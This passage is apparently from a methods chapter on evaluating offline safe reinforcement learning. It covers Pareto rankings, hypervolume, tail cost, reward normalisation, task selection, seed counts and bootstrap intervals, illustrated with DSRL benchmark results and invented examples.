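The criterion can be more selective elsewhere. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight online algorithms on industrial planning problems such as scheduling a chemical plant or running a power grid. Across the eight settings in its main results, an average of 2.75 algorithms were efficient, and in two settings a single algorithm beat all the others on both scores. An efficient algorithm could still be unsafe. TRPO-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty, was efficient in seven settings but kept within the cost limit of 25 in only five.

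### Weighted scores

To get a full ranking, a researcher can combine the two numbers into reward − w × cost, where w is the amount of reward that one unit of normalised cost is worth. Three values of w give three different winners on CarGoal1:

| Method | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.18 | 0.10 | **−0.88** |
| BC-All | 0.32 | **0.23** | −0.93 |
| COptiDICE | 0.24 | 0.08 | −1.81 |
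| BCQ-Lag | 0.31 | 0.08 | −2.65 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.38 | 0.05 | −3.91 |
| CDT | 0.42 | 0.06 | −4.18 |
| CPQ | **0.51** | 0.08 | −4.89 |

CPQ scores highest for any weight w below about 0.37, BC-All from there up to 3, and BC-Safe above 3. No choice of w puts BCQ-Lag first, although it wins under the benchmark's safety-first rule, because a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of a plot of reward against cost. BCQ-Lag lies inside that edge. At its cost of 0.78, the straight line from BC-All to CPQ is at a reward of about 0.56, and BCQ-Lag has only 0.47.

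Ramanujam and colleagues avoid choosing a single weight. They first find the Pareto-efficient algorithms, then rescale reward and cost to run from 0 to 1 within each environment and compute

S_α = α R̃ − (1 − α) C̃

for 101 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. R̃ and C̃ are the rescaled reward and cost. The algorithm with the highest score at the largest number of weights is the best performer.

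On CarGoal1, this procedure rescales the scores so that the lowest in the row is 0 and the highest is 1. BC-Safe then wins at 14 of the weights, BC-All at 43 and CPQ at 44. CPQ comes first by one weight even though it has the largest violation.

The result also depends on which other methods are in the table. Suppose someone adds a method with a reward of 0.30 and a cost of 5.00. It can't win because it isn't Pareto-efficient, but it stretches the cost scale. This makes CPQ's violation look small, and CPQ now wins at 76 of the 101 weights. Ramanujam and colleagues themselves warn that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations and favour methods with high reward.

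Under this procedure, an algorithm can also rank as the best when none has done well. In two scheduling environments, RTNEnv and STNEnv, no algorithm came within 35% of the optimal reward while keeping its cost under 25, but TRPO-Lagrangian still counts as the best. Readers need both these results and the number of environments in which each algorithm kept within the cost limit, which Ramanujam and colleagues report side by side.

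A sweep over weights suits users who would trade reward against cost at a fixed but unknown rate. A user with a cost limit has no such rate, since one more hazard step is acceptable at a cost of 15 but not at 20. Sweeping the pass mark suits that user better. On CarGoal1, each of the six efficient methods, including BCQ-Lag, wins over some range of pass marks.

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is a common score in multi-objective optimisation. It measures how much of the plot a set of results covers. *MORL-Prompt* (2024) defines it for objectives that should all be as high as possible:

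H(S) = Λ({q : p_ref ≤ q ≤ p for some p in S})

S is the set of results, p_ref is a reference point that should be worse than all of them, and Λ is the area (or the volume, with more than two objectives). Because cost should be low, the covered region for a single method with reward R and cost C is a rectangle with area

(R − r_ref) × (c_ref − C)

where r_ref and c_ref are the reward and cost at the reference point. For several results, the hypervolume is the area of all the rectangles together, counting any overlap once.

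The score is most useful for a method that produces several policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training for limits of 5, 20 and 40 gives three policies with cost returns of 5, 20 and 30 and rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. With a reference point at a reward of 0 and a cost return of 40, the area is

0.2 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 12

Dividing by 40 gives 0.30, the average reward available to a user who picks the best policy that fits their allowance, when that allowance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. If no policy fits, the reward is 0.

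Hypervolume works less well for comparing single policies. A natural reference point for CarGoal1 is a reward of 0 and a normalised cost of 1, the cost limit, because unsafe methods then cover no area. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided NSGA-II Enhanced with Gray Relational Coefficient for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which concerns stock portfolios, applies constraints more directly by counting only solutions that violate none of them. With the reference point at the limit, BC-All covers 0.26, BC-Safe 0.17, COptiDICE 0.16 and BCQ-Lag 0.10. BCQ-Lag, the usual winner, comes last of the four because the area grows as cost falls further below the limit.

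The winner changes again with a reference cost of 3. CPQ comes first with a score of 1.25, compared with 1.04 for BC-All. *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls* gives a real example of this sensitivity to the reference point.

*Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a standard algorithm scored 0 because its results lay beyond the original reference point, so the researchers chose new bounds to allow a clearer comparison. As a precaution, the paper sensibly recomputes the hypervolume in a traffic task with three reference points, and its method scores highest with all three.

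A related score is the hypervolume contribution, which *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) defines as the change in hypervolume when a result joins a set. This score penalises duplicates. If two excellent methods have the same reward and cost, removing either one leaves the hypervolume unchanged, so both contribute zero.

*Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an alternative called expected utility, which finds the best weighted score in the set for each weight and averages these scores. It needs no reference point, but it assumes that each user trades reward against cost at a fixed rate, so it misses BCQ-Lag just as any other weighted sum does.

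### What the average cost hides

All the rules so far start from a method's average cost. Suppose the car drives 20 test episodes under a cost limit of 20, with a cost return of 0 in 18 episodes and 150 in the other two. The average is 15, so the policy passes with a normalised cost of 0.75, although one episode in ten far exceeds the limit.

The average hides the violations because unused allowance in other episodes offsets them. The 18 clean episodes each fall 20 below the limit of 20, which lowers the average over all 20 episodes by 18. The two bad episodes each exceed the limit by 130, which raises the average by 13. The average cost is therefore 20 − 18 + 13 = 15.

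Three further measures separate such cases:

- The violation rate is the share of episodes with a cost return above κ.
- The violation size is the average excess, C(τ) − κ, over the episodes that break the limit. Some papers may average over all episodes instead, which would give 13 here and not 130, so a paper has to say which it means.
- The tail cost is the average cost return of the worst episodes, usually the worst 10%. Its technical name is conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

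Here is the same car next to two other invented policies with the same average:

| Cost returns in 20 episodes | Average | Violation rate | Violation size | Tail cost (worst 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 in every episode | 15 | 0% | – | 15 |
| 9 in ten, 21 in ten | 15 | 50% | 1 | 21 |
| 0 in eighteen, 150 in two | 15 | 10% | 130 | 150 |

The second policy looks worst if we only consider the violation rate, although it never exceeds the limit by more than one hazard step. The tail cost shows that the third policy is the dangerous one.

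Average cost and violation rate also rank agents differently in published results. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained online agents for a swimming robot with several rules for adjusting the penalty on cost. With a PID rule, the PPO-based agent had an average cost of 22.4 and a violation rate of 28%. The TRPO-based agent had a lower average cost, 21.3, but a higher violation rate, 38%.

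Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the tail directly. For a fraction α of the worst episodes, they define

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost return that a share u of episodes stays at or below. In practice, they run each policy for 100 episodes, sort the cost returns and average the ten highest. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the limit.

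Five standard online algorithms were tested on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, CPO had an average cost of 19 and would pass the usual test, but its tail cost was 139. The worst tenth of its episodes accounted for almost three quarters of its total cost. TRPO-Lagrangian failed the usual test with an average cost of 47, but had a lower tail cost of 110. None of the nine combinations of algorithm and task in the results was tail-safe, with tail costs from 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

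Tetteh and Fleming tried 17 training settings on the navigation task PointGoal1, including one without a constraint. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed above about 130. On some speed-limited running tasks, several methods became tail-safe and kept their reward. The results probably differ because a running robot can often complete an episode that is both safe and rewarding, whereas safe navigation episodes were either rare or earned little reward.

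These agents learned online, so the figures aren't firm evidence about offline methods. But they suggest that tail safety would currently be a poor pass/fail test for DSRL's navigation tasks, because every method might fail. Reporting the tail cost as a number is more informative.

The tail cost is unreliable when there are few test episodes. With DSRL's usual 20 episodes per policy, the worst 10% is two episodes, and one unlucky layout can change the result completely. A hundred episodes per policy is a reasonable minimum. The researcher should also compute the tail cost for each training seed separately before averaging, as Tetteh and Fleming do. Pooling the episodes from all seeds measures something different, because one badly trained policy can then supply the entire tail.

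### Matching the measure to the constraint

Which measure should decide whether a method passes depends on the constraint that the task sets:

| Constraint | Deciding measure |
|---|---|
| Average cost return at most κ | Average cost return |
| Every episode at most κ | Violation rate, which should be zero |
| At most a 5% chance of exceeding κ | Violation rate, which should be at most 5% |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes at most κ | Tail cost |
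| No violation at any step | Share of episodes with any cost at all |

DSRL sets its limit on average cost, so average cost should decide its rankings, with the other measures reported alongside as a warning. Tomilin and colleagues also judge safety only by average cost, and they list this as a limitation.

The last row is needed for methods that aim for zero violations, such as Wang and Zhang's. *EpiFlow* (2026), which also needs no cost limit in training, measures safety by total violations before the episode ends and uses a limit of 10 only to report normalised scores. This count favours policies whose episodes end early. A robot that falls after 50 steps has had little time to break a rule, so the table should also give the average episode length.

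None of these measures can recover information that the cost function leaves out. In CarGoal1, each step inside a hazard has a cost of 1, whether the car is at the edge or the centre. A tail cost of 150 therefore means a long time inside hazards, but not necessarily a serious accident. In one *CRAX* task, the cost increases with how far a robot's foot goes into the hazard, so the cost return reflects both severity and duration.

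### The reward scale

The safety-first rule compares rewards within one task, so rescaling them doesn't change the order. But readers also use normalised reward to judge whether a result is good, and that judgement depends on the two anchors.

DSRL fixes both anchors for each task, but Bai and colleagues define them as the lowest and highest returns in each dataset. Most baseline scores in their main table are identical to the 2024 DSRL scores, which suggests that the table uses DSRL's scale or an identical one.

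The definition matters more in the robustness tests. When the 40% of HopperVelocity trajectories with the highest returns were removed, RCDT's reward fell from 0.80 to 0.46. On a fixed scale, this drop accurately measures the loss. If the top of the scale had dropped along with the data, 0.46 would represent a lower return, and the real loss would be larger.

Scores can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because the reference returns come from recorded runs and a policy can do better or worse than those runs. In the 2024 DSRL results, BCQ-Lag has a reward of 1.05 on HalfCheetahVelocity, which is above the best reference return, but its cost is 18 times the allowed limit. CPQ has a reward of −1.01 on AntVelocity with a cost of zero. Its return is below the worst reference return by about the full distance between the worst and best references. Researchers shouldn't clip such scores,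 because changing −1.01 to 0 would make a complete failure look the same as a policy that matches the worst recorded run.

The upper anchor causes a subtler problem because it is the highest recorded return, whether or not the trajectory was safe. On the invented scale for the car, the lowest return is 5 and the highest is 40. Suppose the drive that earned 40 went through several hazards, and the best drive within the limit earned 29. A safe policy that averages 26 has a normalised reward of 0.60, which looks mediocre, but it scores (26 − 5) / (29 − 5) = 0.88 when measured against the best safe drive.

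This makes low scores on hard tasks difficult to interpret. On CarButton1, BC-Safe was the only safe baseline in 2024, and it earned a reward of 0.07. CPQ earned 0.42, but at almost ten times the allowed cost. BC-Safe may have failed to learn the task, or a safe policy may not be able to earn much more, and we can't tell which from the normalised reward.

The lower anchor can distort scores in the opposite direction, because a single disastrous drive in the records would make every method look good and almost equal. If the worst recorded drive had a return of −60 instead of 5, the policy with a return of 26 would score 0.86, and one with 24 would score 0.84.

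A second score, measured against a safe reference, helps with the upper anchor. The easiest reference to find is the best safe trajectory in the data, but its return may come from a lucky layout, while a policy's reward is averaged over many layouts. The average return of an agent trained online at the same cost limit is a fairer reference. *SafeOR-Gym* uses an optimisation solver to find the best reward achievable under all the constraints, which is possible because most of its problems are deterministic and fully specified. Any safe reference depends on the cost limit, so it should supplement DSRL's fixed scale, not replace it.

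### A compact report for one task

A table for one task can show all of this in a few rows. The example below compares two invented policies for the car, each tested for 100 episodes with a cost limit of 20. Policy X has a cost return of 0 in 90 episodes and 150 in the other ten. Policy Y has a cost return of 12 in half its episodes and 18 in the rest.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward return | 26 | 24 |
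| Normalised reward, fixed task scale | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Reward relative to the safe reference | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Average cost return | 15 | 15 |
| Normalised cost | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Violation rate | 10% | 0% |
| Violation size | 130 | – |
| Tail cost (worst 10%) | 150 | 18 |

Readers can use the raw returns to apply another scale or limit. Each cost limit needs its own table, because averaging over limits can hide a violation. The main scores need confidence intervals. The caption should give the cost limit, the constraint type, the number of episodes and seeds, the reward anchors and the source of the safe reference.

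A plot of reward against cost, with a point for each method and a line at the cost limit, makes near misses and wide margins easy to see. The plot should include the do-nothing policy and the version of the new method that ignores cost.

The researcher can still use the safety-first rule to name a winner if the paper also gives the range of pass marks over which that policy wins. In the example, policy X wins under this rule and is the right choice if only the average matters. An operator who can't accept 150 steps inside hazards in one drive out of ten would choose policy Y and give up 8% of the reward return.

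## Comparing methods across tasks and seeds

The best method on CarGoal1 may do badly on the other 37 tasks, so researchers have to combine results from many tasks before recommending a method. Which method ranks first can depend on which tasks they include, how they summarise the results and how many policies they train.

### The choice of tasks

The main results table in the 2023 DSRL preprint covers a selection of representative tasks, including three from MetaDrive. On those three, Liu and colleagues report an average cost of 1.20 for BC-Safe, which is over the limit. In their appendix, which covers all nine MetaDrive tasks, the average is 0.58. The difference comes from one task, hardsparse, where BC-Safe has a cost of 3.25, compared with 0.14 to 0.40 on the other eight. Of the 84 possible sets of three tasks, 28 include hardsparse, and BC-Safe's average cost is over the limit in all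 28. The selection also affects how the methods rank, because BCQ-Lag has a lower average cost than BC-Safe on the three tasks (1.01) but a higher one on all nine (2.05).

The choice of tasks can also change which of two methods ranks higher. The table below applies the safety-first rule task by task to the BC-Safe and CDT scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2024.

| Tasks | BC-Safe wins | CDT wins | Tied or both unsafe |
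|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and Button tasks (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| All Safety-Gymnasium tasks (21) | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| All 38 tasks | 15 | 18 | 5 |

Two researchers with eight tasks each could therefore publish opposite conclusions. These scores are out of date as a ranking, because newer methods stay within the limit on more tasks and later reruns suggest that CDT's true navigation costs are higher. But recent papers still use very different sets of tasks. *DexDICE* covers all 38, Bai and colleagues cover 34, and Keswani and colleagues cover 26, while the O3SRL paper uses only the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks for its main results. *GAS* (2026), which concerns methods built on generative models, uses 12 tasks, all Run or Circle, so its results don't show how a method performs with buttons, movable boxes or traffic.

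Omi and colleagues measured the effect of task choice in their tuning study, which covers ten offline methods without cost limits. They drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes from their 57 continuous-control datasets. They then counted how often a subset had a different winner from the full collection on both of their summary scores:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
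| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the figure was about 10%. A researcher who chooses tasks after seeing the results can distort a comparison much more than chance would. On the full collection, the best method was ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions. Omi and colleagues searched the random subsets and found one of ten datasets on which the decision transformer was clearly best, and one of 12 on which BCQ was.

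They also grouped the datasets by source, such as human control, a scripted controller or a trained agent. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged about 0.17 between these groups, lower than the 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. DSRL also mixes sources, since hand-written drivers produced the MetaDrive data and trained agents produced the rest. A lead in MetaDrive may therefore be a poor guide to the other two suites, and papers should report the three separately.

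The safest choice is to run all 38 tasks. A researcher who can't run them all should fix a selection rule before seeing any results. *Certified Safety Curation* uses every task that appears in any of the papers it compares itself with, and adopts their cost limits. This makes it hard to pick favourable tasks, although it repeats any bias in the earlier selections.

### Nearly identical tasks in two simulators

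Even tasks with the same name can give different results. In a Circle task, a robot earns reward for driving around a circle and incurs cost for leaving the permitted area. Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym each have four such tasks in DSRL. Liu and colleagues observed that many methods struggled to stay safe in the first simulator but managed it in the second, although the task definitions are almost identical. Their 2024 scores show a difference for every method:

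| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: safe tasks, average cost | Bullet-Safety-Gym: safe tasks, average cost |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 2 of 4, 1.48 | 4 of 4, 0.76 |
| CDT | 1 of 4, 1.50 | 2 of 4, 1.20 |
| CPQ | 1 of 4, 2.33 | 3 of 4, 0.59 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 of 4, 4.20 | 0 of 4, 2.55 |
| BC-All | 0 of 4, 4.75 | 0 of 4, 4.10 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0 of 4, 4.96 | 0 of 4, 3.61 |
| COptiDICE | 0 of 4, 6.96 | 0 of 4, 2.95 |

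The gap is consistent, but four of the seven methods are unsafe everywhere. One of CPQ's three successes in Bullet-Safety-Gym has a reward of 0.00, so the robot probably did nothing useful.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Safety-Gymnasium's generally longer episodes and shorter simulated time steps. Its Circle tasks last 500 steps, while Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle tasks last 200, 300, 300 and 500. The explanation is plausible because longer episodes give small errors more opportunity to compound. With shorter time steps, each action also has less effect, which makes good and bad actions harder to tell apart.

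They didn't test the explanation, and the evidence for it is mixed. AntCircle is the only Circle task in Bullet-Safety-Gym that lasts 500 steps, and six of the seven methods have a higher cost there than their average on the other three. *GAS* also classes AntCircle as complex, along with Safety-Gymnasium's Circle tasks, partly because of its length. But an ant has four legs and eight controls, so it is also harder to steer than a car. The two suites also differ in their robots, physics engines, datasets and cost limits, although Safety-Gymnasium's limits are twice as high, which should make its normalised costs lower.

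A direct test would compare two versions of a task that use the same car and simulator. In the second version, the researcher would halve the length of each step, double the number of steps and double the cost limit, so that the car could spend the same share of its time outside the area. The researcher would need new datasets for both versions. If the methods became less safe with the shorter steps, the explanation would have much better support.

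### Averages that hide violations

CDT exceeds the cost limit on 17 of the 38 tasks in the 2024 results, even though its normalised cost averaged over all 38 is 0.99, which is within the limit. Low costs on some tasks, such as 0.01 on HalfCheetahVelocity, offset the violations in the average. An operator who needs a safe driving policy does not benefit from a running robot staying well below its own limit.

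The problem persists with better methods. *DexDICE* keeps the average cost of each suite within the limit but exceeds the limit on seven tasks. It reports both the suite averages and the per-task results, so readers can see the violations.

An average can also make a mostly safe method look unsafe, because normalised cost can't fall below 0 but has no fixed upper bound. Bai and colleagues list a cost of 14.93 for FISOR on PointCircle1. A method with that score on one task could have zero cost on 13 others and still average more than 1.

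Counting the tasks on which a method stays within the cost limit avoids both problems. In the 2024 results, the count is 31 for BC-Safe and 21 for CDT. But this count treats a cost of 1.01 the same as one of 14.93, and it can change a lot when many costs are close to 1. CDT's count falls to 18 if the threshold is 0.95 and rises to 24 if it is 1.10.

The average excess adds the size of the violations. For M tasks with normalised costs C₁ to C_M, it is

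(1/M) Σ max(Cₘ − 1, 0)

A task within the limit adds zero to the average excess, so staying well under the limit on one task can't offset a violation on another. The average excess is 0.15 for BC-Safe and 0.22 for CDT. Averaged over only the unsafe tasks, it is 0.82 for BC-Safe and 0.50 for CDT. BC-Safe therefore breaks the limit on fewer tasks, but by more when it does. Most of its excess comes from CarCircle2 and hardsparse.

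Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores. Their curve shows the share of training runs that score above each possible value. For cost, the natural version is the share at or below each value, and its height at 1 is the share of safe runs. The DSRL table has no results for single runs, but the task averages give an idea of the shape:

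| Normalised cost at most | BC-Safe, tasks out of 38 | CDT, tasks out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 31 | 21 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 30 |
| 2.0 | 36 | 36 |
| 3.0 | 36 | 38 |

BC-Safe is ahead at low costs, but CDT has fewer extreme failures. If the curve plots single runs, one very bad run could move it by only one step, however bad it was.

### Reward from safe results only

Reward also needs to be summarized, but including unsafe policies would credit methods for reward earned by violating safety constraints. One option is to average each method's reward over only the tasks where it is safe. In the 2024 results, this average is 0.53 for CDT and 0.33 for BC-Safe.

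These averages cover different tasks. BC-Safe is safe on seven of the eight Goal and Button tasks, where safe rewards are low, and CDT is safe on none of them. If BC-Safe had exceeded the limit on CarButton2, where its reward is −0.01, its average would have risen from 0.33 to 0.34. A method can therefore raise its average by exceeding the limit on hard tasks.

Comparing the two methods only on the 18 tasks where both are safe gives 0.53 and 0.39, so the difference in tasks caused more than a quarter of the original gap. But this comparison leaves out 20 tasks, including every Goal and Button task, and adding more methods would usually shrink the common set further.

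It is better to keep every task and replace an unsafe policy's reward with that of a do-nothing policy. This is roughly the reward an operator would get if they rejected the unsafe policy, had no other, and left the car parked. The 2024 results don't include a do-nothing policy, but if we assume its reward is 0, CDT averages 0.29 over all 38 tasks and BC-Safe averages 0.27. CDT's large lead on the tasks where it is safe almost disappears when the tasks where it is unsafe are included.

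### Sixty episodes from three policies

Most papers train a few policies per task and test each one for a few episodes. In November 2026, Keswani and colleagues used three training runs with 20 test episodes each, the same numbers that DSRL uses at each cost limit.

DSRL reports a ± figure next to each average, which readers could easily mistake for the uncertainty in that average. If the ± figure is the standard deviation over 180 episodes that Liu and colleagues describe, it combines variation across layouts, three cost limits and three seeds. It wouldn't shrink as the number of episodes grows, and it can't show how much the average would change if someone retrained the method.

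Dividing by the square root of the number of episodes doesn't solve the problem, because episodes from the same policy share that policy's faults. If training happened to produce a car that cuts corners, all 20 of its episodes will tend to have high costs. For S policies with E episodes each, the standard error of the average cost is

√(σ_p² / S + σ_e² / (S × E))

Here σ_p is the standard deviation of the true average cost across policies, and σ_e is the standard deviation of cost across episodes of the same policy. Running more episodes reduces only the second term.

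Suppose σ_p is 10 and σ_e is 20. If costs are roughly normal, the typical 95% intervals are as follows:

| Design | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 policies, 20 episodes each | 6.3 | ±27 |
| 3 policies, 1,000 episodes each | 5.8 | ±25 |
| 10 policies, 6 episodes each | 4.1 | ±9 |

Treating the 60 episodes in the first design as independent would give an interval of about ±6, which is too narrow because those episodes provide only about as much information as 12 episodes from separately trained policies. The intervals for three policies are especially wide because three values also give a poor estimate of σ_p. Spreading the same 60 episodes over ten policies makes the interval two-thirds narrower but requires seven more training runs.

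If an operator has already chosen one saved policy, the other seeds don't matter, and the researcher should test that policy for as many episodes as possible. A paper about a training method has to show what usually happens when someone trains a policy with that method, so the researcher needs to run more seeds.

To find how many seeds are enough for online safe RL, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, and over reward and cost, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Further seeds narrowed it less, and with ten it was still around ±30% on the hardest tasks. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. Offline methods may vary less, since every run trains on the same data,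 but this should be checked.

### What zero violations can prove

Suppose a policy completes n test episodes without once exceeding the limit. If its probability of a violation in any episode is p, and the episodes are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

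If 20 episodes pass without a violation, the true share of episodes with violations could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. With 60 such episodes, it could be as high as 4.9%. Showing that violations occur in fewer than 1% of episodes takes 299 episodes without a violation.

When 60 episodes come from three policies, the 4.9% applies to the average violation probability of those three policies, not to the next policy someone trains. If a share q of training runs produces unsafe policies, three runs will all be safe with probability (1 − q)³, which is still 5% when q is 63%. Three safe policies are therefore compatible with a method that fails in more than half of its training runs. The upper bound on q is still 45% with five safe policies and 26% with ten, even if the test episodes identify every unsafe policy.

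### Intervals for reward and cost together

Agarwal and colleagues developed their tools for benchmarks with many tasks and few runs. They trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and looked at what researchers would have concluded from smaller samples. The median score across games, the usual summary at the time, needed 50 to 100 runs per game to be reliable.

They recommend the interquartile mean instead. It pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This works well for reward, where a score like CPQ's −1.01 on AntVelocity would otherwise distort the average. But for cost, it discards the highest values, which matter most. BC-Safe's nine MetaDrive costs have a mean of 0.58, but discarding the two lowest and two highest removes the violation on hardsparse and leaves a mean of 0.25. A method could be unsafe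 in almost a quarter of its runs without any of those runs affecting the interquartile mean. Researchers should therefore summarise cost with the share of safe runs and the average excess.

A stratified bootstrap gives an interval for any of these summaries. Its standard version treats each run as one score, but in safe RL a run has both a reward and a cost, and they have to stay together:

1. For each task, draw as many training runs as there are in the results, with replacement. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all. Keep each run's reward and cost as a pair. If one policy supplied the results at several cost limits, keep those together too.
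2. Recalculate every summary from the drawn runs, including the number of tasks within the limit.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results for each summary is its interval.

Suppose one task has three runs with costs of 0.95, 0.98 and 1.20. Their average is 1.04, which is above the limit, so the task counts as unsafe. But when three runs are drawn with replacement, the average is within the limit in 8 of the 27 equally likely draws, so the task counts as safe in about 30% of the repetitions. A method with many such tasks gets a wide interval for its number of safe tasks.

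Agarwal and colleagues found that confidence intervals from three runs per task were too narrow, but that ten runs gave good intervals for summaries over all tasks. For the average on a single game, even 30 runs were often too few. They also recommend calculating an interval for the difference between two methods when their separate intervals overlap, because overlap doesn't rule out a real difference.

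Intervals also make results on one task easier to judge. On AntVelocity, *Certified Safety Curation* reports a cost return of 6 ± 4 (95% interval) for BC-Safe over five seeds. The limit is 20, so BC-Safe is clearly safe there. For BC-All, the paper gives a cost of 175 from a single training run, which shows that this policy is unsafe but not how much BC-All varies across runs.

The bootstrap above estimates how much results would vary across new training runs on the same tasks. Resampling the tasks as well would show how much the result depends on the task list, and Agarwal and colleagues found much wider intervals when they did this. However, DSRL's tasks aren't independent. PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 are closely related, and all nine MetaDrive tasks involve the same kind of driving. A simpler check is to leave out one family of tasks at a time and see whether the top-ranked method changes.

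The last tool, the probability of improvement, is the chance that a run of method X beats a run of method Y on a randomly chosen task. On each task, the researcher compares every run of X with every run of Y, counts 1 for each win by X and ½ for each tie, and divides by the number of pairs, then averages the results over tasks. Agarwal and colleagues compare runs by score alone. For safe RL, a safe run should beat an unsafe one. If both are safe, the one with the higher reward should win, and if both are unsafe, the one with the lower cost should win.

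Here is an invented example for one task:

| | Run 1: reward, cost | Run 2: reward, cost | Run 3: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.62, 0.95 | 0.70, 1.10 |
| Method Y | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.52, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.80 |

X's average cost is 0.98, so X would count as safe and rank first in the usual table. But X's third policy is unsafe and loses to all three of Y's. X wins six of the nine comparisons, so its probability of improvement is 67%. Judging each run separately also fits the objective better, because the cost limit applies to each policy and people deploy a single policy, not an average of three. It does require enough episodes to judge each policy reliably.

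The probability of improvement doesn't measure the size of a win, so it can't replace the reward summary, but it is useful for testing bold claims. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the original version to published results on Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had a probability of only 50% to 70%.

### A specimen results table

The following table uses invented results for all 38 tasks, with ten seeds per method and each task's tightest DSRL limit. Brackets show 95% bootstrap intervals. The excess is averaged over runs. The reward column replaces each unsafe run's reward with that of the do-nothing policy, then takes an ordinary mean, because an interquartile mean would discard many of the unsafe runs.

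| Method | Tasks within the limit | Safe runs | Average excess | Reward | Probability of beating BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 38 | – | 0.00 | 0.02 | 36% (32–40) |
| BC-Safe | 27 (24–30) | 68% (64–72) | 0.21 (0.17–0.26) | 0.24 (0.22–0.26) | – |
| Best earlier method | 32 (30–34) | 81% (78–84) | 0.09 (0.06–0.12) | 0.33 (0.31–0.35) | 66% (62–70) |
| New method | 33 (30–35) | 83% (80–86) | 0.15 (0.11–0.20) | 0.37 (0.35–0.39) | 69% (65–73) |

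The new method probably earns more reward than the best earlier one. It stays within the limit on one more task, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and its violations are larger on average. The researcher could claim a higher reward at a similar rate of safe runs, but not better safety.

The paper should publish the following with this table:

- The same table for each suite and each cost limit.
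- The reward and cost for every task, with the violation rate and tail cost.
- The rule for choosing the tasks, if the comparison leaves any out.
- The number of seeds and test episodes, and a statement of what the bootstrap resampled.
- An interval for the difference between the new method and the best earlier one.
- The file of raw returns for every test episode.
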